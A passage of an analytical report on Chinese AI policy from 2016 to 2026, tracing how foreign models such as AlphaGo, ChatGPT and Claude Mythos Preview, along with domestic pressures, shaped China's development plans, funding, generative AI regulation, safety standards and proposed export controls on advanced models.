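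That is an upper limit on AlphaGo's effect, because other things could also have made them hurry. Wu's slides attribute the decision to advice from leaders that the project should "lay eggs along the way", meaning produce useful results before it was finished. The slides do not connect this advice with AlphaGo. The NDRC was also working on AI and issued its own three-year plan in May 2016. The academy and the science ministry may not have wanted to leave AI to a more powerful ministry.

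The two official accounts differ slightly on dates. Li Meng, the vice-minister who spoke at the briefing, said the academicians made their proposal in July 2016, whereas Wu dates the proposal to May and the leadership's reply to July. Both proposal dates fall between the two AlphaGo matches. Li also described Xi Jinping's written comments on AI, including a remark that the technology would profoundly change human life and the world. Nearly the same words appear in Wu's slides under July 2016, and they became the plan's opening sentence a year later.

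### What the plan responded to

The plan's section on its rationale does not mention AlphaGo, Google or any other company, according to DigiChina's translation, *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017). Li did not mention AlphaGo at the briefing either. When a reporter asked about America's dominance, Li said the plan was not meant to challenge any country. But leaving a foreign victory out of an official text is weak evidence that it had no influence, since officials had reason not to advertise it. De Seta, a scholar of Chinese digital culture, recounts that the authorities forbade websites and platforms to cover the Ke Jie match in any form, including written commentary, probably to protect national pride.

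Foreign technology clearly influenced Pan's *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016), but his argument did not depend on one AlphaGo match. Before discussing AlphaGo, Pan cites Google's purchase of a deep-learning company, Microsoft's chatbot in China and IBM's medical software. He also uses AlphaGo to illustrate one of his five research directions, turning large amounts of data into knowledge. The other four are crowd intelligence on the internet, systems that combine several media, cooperation between people and machines, and autonomous machines. The 2017 plan adopted all five.

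AlphaGo also did not convince the planners that human-level AI was near. Pan thought machines were unlikely to surpass general human intelligence in the next 60 years, and Li expected AI to come close to human intelligence around 2050. The planners wanted to use AI in factories, hospitals and cities. In support, Pan noted that China's industrial robot sales had risen 54% in 2014, to 56,000, and that more than 330 Chinese cities were building "intelligent city" systems.

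The plan lists similar domestic reasons. Economic growth had slowed, so the country needed a "new engine" of development. The population was ageing, the environment was under strain, and the government wanted better public services and more control over social stability. The headline targets are mostly about the size of the industry:

| Deadline | Core AI industry | Related industries | Technical aim |
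|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | In step with the world's advanced level |
| 2025 | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | World-leading in some technologies and uses |
| 2030 | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | The world's primary AI innovation centre |

These targets are for industrial output and don't commit the state to any spending. Li said central and local government, companies and venture investors would fund the main research programme.

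The plan also gives competition from foreign governments as a reason, warning that the major developed countries are making AI a national strategy. This fits a second trigger that Ding and Kania identified, the three reports that the Obama administration published in late 2016. Ding saw another jump in Chinese searches after they appeared, and said that some policymakers concluded that the United States was much further ahead in planning for AI. The reports came out after drafting began, so they could have affected the plan's content but not the decision to write one. The reaction to them shows that a foreign government's policy document can worry Chinese officials as much as a foreign model. Foreign companies also influenced the content. Li told a Financial Times reporter that the drafters had studied the big international firms and learned mainly how much those firms valued talented people.

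*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) offers two explanations for the plan that do not depend on AlphaGo. Rogier Creemers argues that the plan follows a long tradition of central planning in which the leadership identifies the main problem of the age and assigns every ministry a part in solving it. He compares the plan to a list for Santa Claus and contrasts it with the American Moon landing, which had one clear goal. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster stress the interests of the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence. The plan tied AI to almost every other science programme and created a new office inside the ministry.

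Creemers's account explains the form of the plan better than its timing. A long list of goals does not rule out a Sputnik moment, since the American response to Sputnik also went beyond rockets and included subsidies for mathematics and science teaching. But earlier industrial policy weakens the claim that there was such a moment. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) lists Made in China 2025, which covered robots and semiconductors, and the Internet Plus action plan, which already called for new uses of AI. The government issued both in mid-2015.

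AlphaGo did not cause the 2017 plan, because the work behind the plan had already begun. It probably hastened the plan by making leaders more willing to accept the academy's proposal, though the only direct evidence for this comes from two anonymous advisers. Its clearest effect was to publicise AI, both to the Chinese public and to foreign journalists looking for a simple way to explain the 15-year plan.

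### The April 2025 study session and AI Plus

ChatGPT seems more likely to have caused later policy than AlphaGo was to have caused the 2017 plan, because ChatGPT surprised Chinese companies as well as officials. Politburo study sessions on AI evidently do not closely follow foreign releases, however. The Politburo held its first in October 2018 and its second on 25 April 2025, 29 months after ChatGPT and three months after DeepSeek R1. Leaders responded to ChatGPT in other ways, such as apparently asking the NDRC to coordinate AI policy.

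The 2025 session had more to do with chips than with any model. According to Xinhua's summary, Xi called for breakthroughs in high-end chips and basic software, and for a system of AI hardware and software under China's own control. That month the United States had restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier controls. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, interpreted Xi's words as more bad news for Nvidia in China. The 2017 plan had already listed shortages of chips and basic software, so the controls made an old aim more urgent.

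Xi also urged the Politburo to "face disparities head-on", the closest thing in the summary to a reaction to foreign models, though it does not name one. The summary describes a comprehensive leap in China's AI strength, which fits the confidence that followed R1. Much of the rest is about China's data, factories and large market.

The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, had led the part of the AI 2.0 study on human-machine cooperation and later joined the advisory committee for the 2017 plan. Leaders still hear about new foreign technology partly from people who were planning for AI before AlphaGo.

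AI Plus, the government's programme for spreading AI through the economy, has a more plausible link to ChatGPT. The premier announced it in the government's annual work report in March 2024, 15 months after ChatGPT's release and less than three weeks after OpenAI announced Sora. Sora probably came too late to have much influence on a report that takes months to prepare. The programme takes its name and method from Internet Plus, an earlier programme that promoted the internet in traditional industries.

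The government reaffirmed the programme in its 2025 work report, according to China Policy's *Politburo studies AI developments*. Detailed guidelines followed from the State Council (2025) that August. They cover science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, and set three deadlines:

- By 2027, more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents
- By 2030, more than 90% adoption, with the "intelligent economy" a major source of growth
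- By 2035, a fully "intelligent" economy and society

Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, predicts that the plan will not work. But the official target is looser than the title suggests, because it combines devices with agents and does not specify whether the 90% refers to people, companies or equipment. If a new phone with an AI assistant counts, China could reach 90% without changing how most businesses work.

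The targets show that the government's main goal changed from a large AI industry in 2017 to widespread use of AI in 2025. ChatGPT and its Chinese successors made widespread use realistic, because one general-purpose model can help a teacher, an accountant and a factory manager. The NDRC's new role may also have contributed, since it plans the economy, whereas the science ministry that led the work on the 2017 plan funds research. If so, ChatGPT affected AI Plus partly by changing which agency led the work.

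Other parts of AI Plus have older or domestic origins. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, treats it as a continuation of the 2017 plan. "Open-source and open" was already one of that plan's four basic principles, although the guidelines' promotion of open-source AI also looks like a response to DeepSeek's success. The guidelines also continue the earlier plan's effort to combine state and private money. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, they stress the role of state capital and encourage private investors willing to wait for returns.

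### The 15th Five-Year Plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan covers 2026 to 2030. China's legislature approves each five-year plan in March of its first year, so officials had finished this one before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Neither Mythos nor the American order that cut off Fable 5 in June can have influenced the plan, so any response to them has to come through later measures.

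The plan's computing provisions largely address problems that earlier policy created. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, a discussion among specialists, describes how local governments raced to build data centres to meet national and regional targets, often without enough electricity or clear demand. The new plan calls for "orderly construction" of computing infrastructure, which gives the central government more say over where companies and local governments build.

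The plan also promotes public cloud services, in which many customers share one provider's computers. By one state-backed institute's measure, about 28% of Chinese organisations' computing use goes through the cloud, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. Sharing would let China use its limited supply of advanced chips more fully. The chip controls make sharing more valuable, but it would make sense without them.

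### Guidance funds, vouchers and DeepSeek

Local officials also learn from a national plan what the leadership wants, and some act before it comes out. In June 2017, a month before the State Council published its plan, Tianjin announced a $5 billion fund for AI. After the plan came out, a high-tech zone in Wuhan promised 200 million yuan a year for recruitment and innovation, and Shanghai published its own plan that November. Beijing also announced an AI park in an outlying district, though New America saw no major resources behind it.

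Much of the money moves through government guidance funds, which mix state and private capital. A professional manager chooses the start-ups so that officials do not have to, but a local fund may still prefer companies that promise to move to its city.

Estimates of total state funding are large but uncertain. According to the website Meta-Guide, an October 2025 analysis by the US Federal Reserve Board estimated that local government venture funds invested $912 billion in key industries over a decade, and that nearly 10,000 AI-related companies received about $184 billion. If the second estimate is right, the average company received around $18 million. "AI-related" can include chip designers and security camera makers, so only part of the money went to companies that build frontier models.

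Two national funds date from early 2025:

- The National AI Industry Investment Fund has about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). Meta-Guide gives 600 billion, probably because Chinese accounts count large sums in units of 100 million yuan, and 600 of those units make 60 billion.
- The national venture guidance fund, announced in March 2025, is meant to mobilise about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years for AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields.

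If the venture guidance fund reaches its target, it will provide roughly $7 billion a year. That would add only about 7% to venture investment in China, which KPMG put at about $102 billion in the year to September 2026. The government announced the fund less than two months after DeepSeek released R1, which may have made the fund easier to approve. The AI industry fund cannot have been a response to R1, because its managers registered it in mid-January 2025, a few days before the release.

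State spending on AI infrastructure may be larger than the size of the venture funds suggests. Meta-Guide cites a Bank of America forecast that AI capital expenditure in China would reach 600–700 billion yuan in 2025, with up to 400 billion from the government and about 172 billion from internet companies. The forecast for internet companies looks too low. Tencent spent 79 billion yuan in 2025 and Alibaba spent 99 billion from April to December, which together exceed 172 billion, although some of this spending had nothing to do with AI. The government's share was probably smaller than the forecast implied.

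Computing vouchers are a more direct response to the chip shortage. A local government gives a company a voucher that covers part of its bill for rented computing power. *Artificial Intelligence*, from MERICS, a German research institute on China, confirms that developers of large language models can receive such subsidies. The method suits small companies that cannot afford their own data centres, and it brings customers to data centres that local governments have already helped build. But vouchers do not add to the supply of chips, so if every developer in a city receives one and the supply of good chips stays the same, part of the subsidy will raise the price of computing power.

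State investors also bought into DeepSeek in 2026, putting at least 21 billion yuan ($3 billion) into its second funding round. That is more than a third of the size of the National AI Industry Investment Fund. DeepSeek did not need the state's money, since plenty of other investors were willing. The state investors may have wanted profits, access to its models or influence, though most investors in the round got no vote. DeepSeek's own latest model, rather than an American one, most likely prompted the investment.

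### Whether such policies raise innovation

*Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, by Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, examines AI policies and patents in 42 countries. Like the study of new Chinese firms, it uses difference-in-differences, here to compare inventors whose country had adopted a national AI policy with inventors elsewhere. It follows the same people over time, so the result does not simply reflect the rise of China or the arrival of better inventors.

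The study measures an AI patent's novelty by how little its text resembles that of other AI patents of its time. Novel patents are more likely than others to become breakthroughs, but also more likely to receive no citations.

After a policy began, inventors filed more of these unusual patents, which also made up a larger share of their work. Total AI patent output in countries with AI policies kept growing, but more slowly than in the comparison group, and later patents cited these inventors' work less on average. Output began to catch up after about three years, especially for breakthrough patents. Liu and colleagues conclude that these policies encourage inventors to take risks that private companies would avoid, with some losses in the short term.

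They also argue that an outside shock could not explain the pattern, because governments draft policies too slowly for the timing to match. The history of the 2017 plan suggests a possible exception. A foreign breakthrough can make leaders adopt a plan sooner and, over the same period, lead inventors to try unfamiliar methods. If both effects are stronger in the same countries, the study's estimate of the policy's effect would include some of the breakthrough's influence.

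The findings are only a rough guide to China. They hold when Liu and colleagues exclude large countries such as China and the United States, which means that Chinese data don't drive the results, but also that the results may not describe China well. China also relies more than most countries on funding companies directly, steering venture capital and building infrastructure. AI patents were a poor measure of China's ability to build a general language model in 2022.

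The 2017 plan did not prepare China for ChatGPT. The government had wanted the country's AI to match the world's best by 2020, but when ChatGPT came out in 2022, no Chinese company had a comparable chatbot. In November 2017, officials chose four companies for an AI "national team" and gave each a field: smart cities for Alibaba, medical imaging for Tencent, self-driving cars for Baidu and speech recognition for iFlytek. All four were already working in those fields, and none was assigned to build a general language model. Triolo and Webster had predicted that Chinese companies would be among the world leaders in several uses of AI by 2030, but that a government plan might not be the deciding factor.

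The plan may have helped more through education. Wu counted 18 mentions of education in it, and universities soon expanded their AI teaching. However, a 2018 study by the data company Diffbot found that 62% of recent machine-learning graduates from four leading Chinese universities had left for the United States and only 31% had stayed in China. Later graduates could have made a large difference to companies such as DeepSeek, but nobody has measured how many of them the plan produced. State investors bought into DeepSeek only in 2026, when it was already one of the best-known AI companies in the world.

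## Regulation between promoting AI and controlling it

The Chinese state helps fund AI companies, but it also limits what their models may write, who may invest in the companies and where their staff may travel. *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that leaders loosen the rules and use technology to revive the economy when they think Chinese AI is behind and growth is poor, then tighten control again when they think Chinese AI is strong.

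In this theory, a foreign release matters because it can change how China's leaders view the country's AI. ChatGPT should therefore have led to looser rules, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese success, should have led to stricter ones.

### Four periods since 2017

Singer and Sheehan divide Chinese AI policy into four periods:

| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy the theory predicts | What the government did |
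|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go Era, 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Loose | The 2017 AI plan, subsidies, very few AI rules |
| Crackdown Era, 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the US or ahead in key areas | Growth of 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Strict | Rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, fines and investigations of technology companies |
| Catch-Up Era, late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Loose | Softer rules on generative AI, a delayed AI law |
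| Crossroads Era, from early 2025 | Near the frontier, after R1 | Weak | Unclear | Faster adoption of AI, with new limits on staff, investors and content |

In the second period the government stopped Ant Group's share listing at the last minute and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. The CAC's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms required platforms to let users switch off personalised suggestions. Other provisions, such as a duty to spread "positive energy", were too vague to enforce. The rules also created a register of algorithms, which the CAC later adapted for chatbots.

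The theory fits the middle two periods better than the first. Singer and Sheehan write that technological confidence and growth moved together until 2025, but in the Go-Go Era the economy grew well while leaders thought China was still catching up in AI. Policy was loose, which suggests that leaders' sense of being behind mattered more than growth. There was also less to regulate, because few people used AI that could write or hold a conversation. The crackdown began in 2020, the weakest year for growth in decades.

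Chinese leaders rarely say how strong they think their country's AI is, which makes it hard to test the theory that their confidence affects how strictly they regulate it. Inferring their confidence from the strictness of the rules would make the theory impossible to disprove. A fair test needs separate evidence of confidence, such as a model that visibly succeeded or fell short.

### How the generative AI rules changed in 2023

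ChatGPT provided that evidence, and the CAC happened to be writing rules soon afterwards. It published a draft on generative AI in April 2023 and the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in July. The main differences were:

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective steps to improve these qualities |
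| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective steps to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Scope | Developing and using products to serve the public in mainland China, with no stated exemptions | Exempts companies, universities and others that do not offer a service to the public |
| Security assessment and registration | Every public service | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
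| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop and remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no three-month limit |
| Penalties for serious cases not covered by other laws | Suspension or closure of the service and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension of the service |

The changes to data and output mattered most. Training text includes novels, mistakes and contradictory opinions, and language models sometimes invent facts. Singer and Sheehan call the draft's standard effectively impossible to meet. Under the final measures, a company could comply by making a reasonable effort, even if its chatbot still got things wrong.

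The narrower scope let companies train a model, test it and use it internally without first meeting the rules for public services. The lighter penalties made less difference, since 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) was trivial for Baidu. Large companies had more to fear from the suspension of their services, which the CAC could still order.

The CAC also kept its ban on politically unacceptable content. TC260, a standards committee associated with the CAC, later drew up detailed security requirements for generative AI. Companies still found the requirements burdensome, but knew better how to comply. The number of generative AI services registered with the CAC rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024. Singer and Sheehan take the increase as a sign that regulators had become more confident about controlling what chatbots write, though companies also had many more chatbots to register.

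### Who asked for the changes

Scholars and companies both pressed for less strict rules. Researchers held roundtables and published articles proposing changes to particular provisions, which Singer and Sheehan describe as unprecedented pushback from China's AI policy community. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled one analysis "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", a phrase already familiar in Party circles. The phrase let critics of the draft present growth as a security goal rather than a competing one.

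Large technology companies, especially Baidu, lobbied more quietly. Baidu had opened Ernie Bot to invited users a month before the draft measures appeared, and it would have broken a rule against false answers almost immediately. It released the bot to the public two weeks after the final measures took effect.

The NDRC's role also grew. Seven agencies signed the final measures, with the NDRC second, after the CAC. The order of signatures partly reflects influence in the Chinese bureaucracy, and such rankings affect budgets and careers. The NDRC's high place fits the leadership's wish for rules that would not hold back growth. It was also promoting reviews of how new regulations would affect the economy and business confidence. However, neither the signature nor any public record of the negotiations shows which clauses the NDRC changed.

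### ChatGPT, the economy and the chip controls

The timing of the two texts helps to separate the effects of technological competition and economic need. By April 2023, ChatGPT had been out for more than four months and the American chip controls had been in force for six, but the CAC still wrote a very strict draft, so neither shock led directly to lenient rules. ChatGPT first affected Chinese regulation by giving the CAC a new kind of product to control.

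ChatGPT strengthened the critics' case against strict rules. Companies that complained about such rules had been asking for more profit, but after ChatGPT's release they could argue that the rules would keep China behind the United States.

The economy better explains the change between April and July, because youth unemployment rose in those months. The NDRC's reviews also support this explanation, since they applied to regulation in general, including rules unrelated to chatbots. The government would probably have become gentler with technology companies that year even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

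The chip controls have the weakest link to the changes. The final measures reflect them by encouraging companies to share computing power and use secure chips, but a chip shortage does not explain greater tolerance of inaccurate answers. At most, the controls added to a general fear that Chinese AI might not survive further burdens. This evidence suggests that leaders were willing to compromise because of the economy, and that ChatGPT made AI an obvious area for compromise.

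The government also delayed a comprehensive AI law, which experts had discussed with growing interest during the crackdown, and made smaller changes to existing rules instead. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation*, a commentary by the Chinese firm AFD China, defends this approach. It argues that sector rules can deal with concrete problems first, and that courts, local laws and pilot schemes can provide experience for a later national law. By this reasoning, the delay might have been sensible even without pressure to catch up.

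### Controls after DeepSeek R1

Confidence returned after R1, but the economy did not recover. This complicated the theory, which predicts more control when confidence is high and more leniency when the economy is weak. Singer and Sheehan therefore made no firm prediction in July 2025, though they expected more control if the economy improved.

Chinese authorities had reportedly begun to tighten some controls. Authorities in Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek is based, were reportedly screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders, and had told headhunters to stop approaching its staff. Some employees had reportedly handed in their passports because they had access to information that could count as state secrets. Officials had also reportedly told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba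 and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026) cites a May 2026 Bloomberg report that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any trip abroad. Reuters could not immediately confirm the report.

The government used the earlier crackdown to discipline companies and control what people read, whereas it introduced these measures after R1 mainly to keep valuable people and knowledge in China. R1 is a convincing cause because DeepSeek had few secrets that foreigners wanted before it built a model near the frontier.

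R1 is a less convincing cause of the new content rules. In mid-March 2025, less than two months after R1's release, regulators adopted a requirement to label AI-generated material, so they must have begun work on it before R1's release. The rule took effect that September and requires both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata. It extended a labelling requirement in the earlier deepfake rules.

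The government continued to support the industry alongside these controls. In August 2025 the NDRC promised more help for private companies so that China could produce more "dark horses", which Fortune (2025) took as a likely reference to start-ups such as DeepSeek. The NDRC also promised better national planning at the same briefing.

### Loss of control in Chinese safety standards

Chinese officials and their advisers had begun to worry about AI risks beyond content before Claude Mythos Preview appeared. Until 2022, "AI safety" in China largely meant controlling information. By late 2023, a growing number of senior academics close to the government were warning of catastrophic risks, including AI that people could no longer control. Around the time of R1's release, 16 Chinese companies made safety commitments similar to those international companies had made in Seoul in May 2024.

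In September 2025 this concern appeared in an official technical document, TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that the framework showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. China Daily (2025) reported that it raises the possibility of AI "vying with humanity for control". The framework also covers more familiar social risks, such as emotional dependence on humanlike chatbots. By the end of 2025 the government had proposed rules for humanlike AI, and it took comments on them until 25 January 2026, according to Scientific American.

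TC260 issued ethics and safety guidelines for AI applications in May 2026, six weeks after the release of Mythos Preview. The World Internet Conference (2026) reported that the guidelines call for human leadership over AI systems and serve as a technical reference. TC260 would probably have written similar guidelines without Mythos, given the 2025 framework.

The same month, the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued guidelines on AI agents. The guidelines include security safeguards and 19 suggested uses, and repeat the AI Plus adoption target for 2027, according to Caixin Global's *China issues guidelines to standardize AI agent development* (2026). Officials evidently thought they could promote agents and regulate them at the same time.

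### The language of prevention in 2026

Mythos Preview was the theory's first real test after publication. China was again behind in an important ability, and its economy was still weak. According to the theory, both should have led to looser rules, but officials instead talked more about preventing danger.

In June, a week after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the NDRC vice-minister Zhou Haibing spoke of managing risks and strengthening prevention, and attributed the message to Xi Jinping. In July Xi appeared for the first time at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Xi praised openness but also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI "always remains under human control", as translated in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes another passage, in which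 Xi said countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American research institute that wants governments to restrain AI, compiled the statements to show that China is willing to cooperate.

Much of this language had been used before. Xi warned the Politburo of unprecedented risks in April 2025, and discussions of AI Plus had already included monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. In 2026 more parts of the government repeated the message, and more often. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that in September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks to be set up quickly.

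China also began reviving its AI law before Anthropic announced Mythos. On 12 March, almost four weeks earlier, the justice minister, He Rong, promised to speed up research on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). A revised Cybersecurity Law with provisions on AI had taken effect on 1 January. In May a vice-minister of justice listed comprehensive AI legislation among the year's priorities, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026), which presents the law largely as a way to support innovation.

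On 31 July the NDRC said it would speed up the AI law. In the same briefing its spokesperson praised breakthroughs in Chinese AI and the trillion-parameter models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). Moonshot had released Kimi K3 two weeks earlier. This fits the theory better, since officials were confident about Chinese models when they promised to speed up the law.

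The NDRC gave more detail at a briefing on 3 November. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its innovation department, promised a basic, comprehensive AI law as well as laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. Caixin reported that safety standards and ethical guidelines would cover the whole life of an AI system. Developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose safety incidents and vulnerabilities. To make compliance easier, the government planned transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try new products under looser rules. It would also continue to encourage open AI development, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*, a Vietnamese report.

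Wang mentioned several AI safety incidents around the world that year, but the summary by Sina Finance (2026) does not name them or mention Mythos. Wang added that a Chinese model had recently helped deal with an international security incident. This account therefore presented Chinese AI as part of the remedy for dangers from foreign AI.

The economy had not strengthened enough to explain the tougher tone. On the day of the NDRC's briefing, two economists told Lianhe Zaobao (*中国加强AI就业替代风险预警*, 2026) that AI was not crowding out other investment in China, because demand for investment was weak. One said too few assets offered a good enough return.

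China still had no comprehensive AI law by December, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Officials had promised one in March, May, July and November, so repeated promises to speed up legislation are weak evidence that regulation is tightening.

### Proposals to keep Chinese models at home

The most concrete new controls concern exports. In May, Chinese legal experts proposed three levels of regulation for open-source AI. Developers of basic tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or within China. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of the experts' discussion.

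On 7 July Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had spent the past month discussing limits on foreign access to China's best models with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The talks, which NDRC officials also attended, covered closed and open-weight models, new limits on who could fund AI start-ups, and making leaks or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law. The Straits Times carried the report as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*. The report cites three unnamed people, two of whom said officials were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China.

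The American order that cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 may have influenced Beijing as much as the models did. It came on 12 June, around the time the Chinese talks began. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggested that Beijing had watched Washington gain control over the release of dangerous models and wanted a similar power. But the experts' roundtable took place before the order, so the idea of restricting Chinese models did not come from the order.

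On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts six AI technologies that China would ban from export and 17 that would need a licence. A company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or other core technology of a large model that met any one of three conditions:

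- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It has world-leading ability.

The third condition is very broad. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), it means ranking in the world's top ten in a recognised evaluation, which could measure performance, safety, training efficiency or even number of uses. No released Chinese model met the first condition in October, because the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four models met the second, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, but a developer could avoid it by building a model with just under 2 trillion parameters.

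Some entries in the draft closely match the fears about Mythos. It would ban exports of AI that writes and disguises malicious code for attacks on critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would need an export licence if it met certain thresholds, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The ministry justified the restrictions with nearly the same words about human control that Xi had used in Shanghai.

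Fear of foreign AI cannot explain the whole package. The other 17 entries cover solar power and biomedicine, and China has long used the list to protect industries in which it leads. In 2020 it added algorithms after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its American business was sold. An HK01 commentary on the October draft argued that China had moved from fearing foreign chokepoints to guarding its own strategic assets. That fits Singer and Sheehan's theory well, because a country restricts technology exports only when it believes others want the technology.

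The draft was also much milder than the July talks had suggested. In answers published by IT之家, the commerce ministry said that foreigners' use of a restricted model through an API, website or app would not count as an export. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and exports connected with open-source releases would normally get automatic licences. The ministry also said it had listened to the main companies before publishing the draft, which already contained many concessions, whereas in 2023 companies had to argue for concessions after publication.

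Comments closed on 15 November, and the list was still a draft when Akin described it on 20 November. However, a registration requirement took effect at once and applies until the final list appears. Companies must register exports of the 40 technologies before making them, as well as exports already under way. This covers selling or licensing technology to foreigners and transferring control to a foreign owner, as in Meta's attempt to buy Manus. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this interim system and thinks officials want data before deciding what to license.

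By 22 October, six days later, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases and overseas licensing, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models. So far, the new system has given officials information but has not visibly stopped a release.

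The events of 2026 therefore support only part of the theory. Export controls fit the confidence that followed R1 and K3, but they came despite the weak economy. Singer and Sheehan's theory also barely accounts for danger as a separate motive for regulation. An inaccurate chatbot mainly risks misleading people, and leaders could tolerate that in 2023 for the sake of growth. But a model that can break into a power company's network is a threat no matter how far behind Chinese AI is.

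### Forecasts for a Chinese Mythos

Officials will face this choice more sharply when a Chinese laboratory builds a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. In July, ChinaTalk described three ways they might respond:

1. **Open release.** The laboratory publishes the weights as usual. Officials leave the model alone but examine later ones more strictly.
2. **Staged access.** Ministries and important state companies use the model first to repair their own systems. Trusted private companies follow, and the public eventually gets a version with strong safeguards.
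3. **A secret model.** The state keeps the full model for itself, and the laboratory releases a weakened one.

Four members of the ChinaTalk team gave their own odds:

| Forecaster | Open release | Staged access | Secret model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

They disagree most about secrecy. Irene Zhang argues that the talk of prevention makes an uncontrolled release unlikely, and that China kept its nuclear and satellite programmes secret for years. A model would be easier to hide than a weapons factory, because nobody outside the country knows how much computing power China has. Jordan thinks Xi learned from the crackdown that the state cannot produce such breakthroughs alone, but also thinks the security services would not want to give everyone hacking tools.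 Aqib considered an open release more likely after Moonshot launched K3 with no sign of official scrutiny.

Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie predicted in June that China would have a model on a par with Mythos by the end of 2026. No published test appears to show that any Chinese model had reached Mythos's hacking ability by early December. Epoch AI estimated in October that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was still well behind the best closed models in hacking, and Zhipu's next flagship is late. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro is closer to the frontier on general benchmarks, but those do not measure hacking well.

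Events since July fit the open-release scenario best, because Chinese companies have continued to publish the weights of their strongest models. But those models did not force the decision that ChinaTalk described. The October draft does not restrict domestic access, so it creates neither the staged access nor the state monopoly of the other two scenarios. It could still affect the outcome, because a company that wanted to publish a Chinese equivalent of Mythos would probably need an export licence. If officials granted the licence automatically, as they propose to do for open-source releases, open release would follow. Zhang's forecast is harder to check, since outsiders might never learn that a secret model existed.

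## How Chinese officials and commentators see the race with the United States

Some Chinese writers treat the most capable models as a source of national power, while others care more about spreading useful AI through the economy. Officials' views on what China is racing for would partly determine whether they let a Chinese laboratory publish a model as good at hacking as Mythos. Many Chinese writers regard American warnings about AI as marketing or as an attempt to hold China back, though Communist Party publications have begun to describe the danger as real.

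### How much each speaker reveals about policy

China's leaders rarely explain their AI strategy in detail, so outsiders piece it together from speakers of very different standing.

| Speaker | Main audience | What the words can show |
|---|---|---|
| Xi and other leaders | Officials, foreign governments | The agreed position, in general terms |
| Party journals | Party officials | Ideas that officials can safely repeat |
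| Ministry spokespeople | Foreign governments and journalists | The government's reply to a particular event |
| State newspapers | The public, foreign readers | Arguments the Party wants to spread |
| Government think tanks | Officials, foreign specialists | Options under discussion, or one author's opinion |
| Military writers | Officers | How the armed forces might use a technology |
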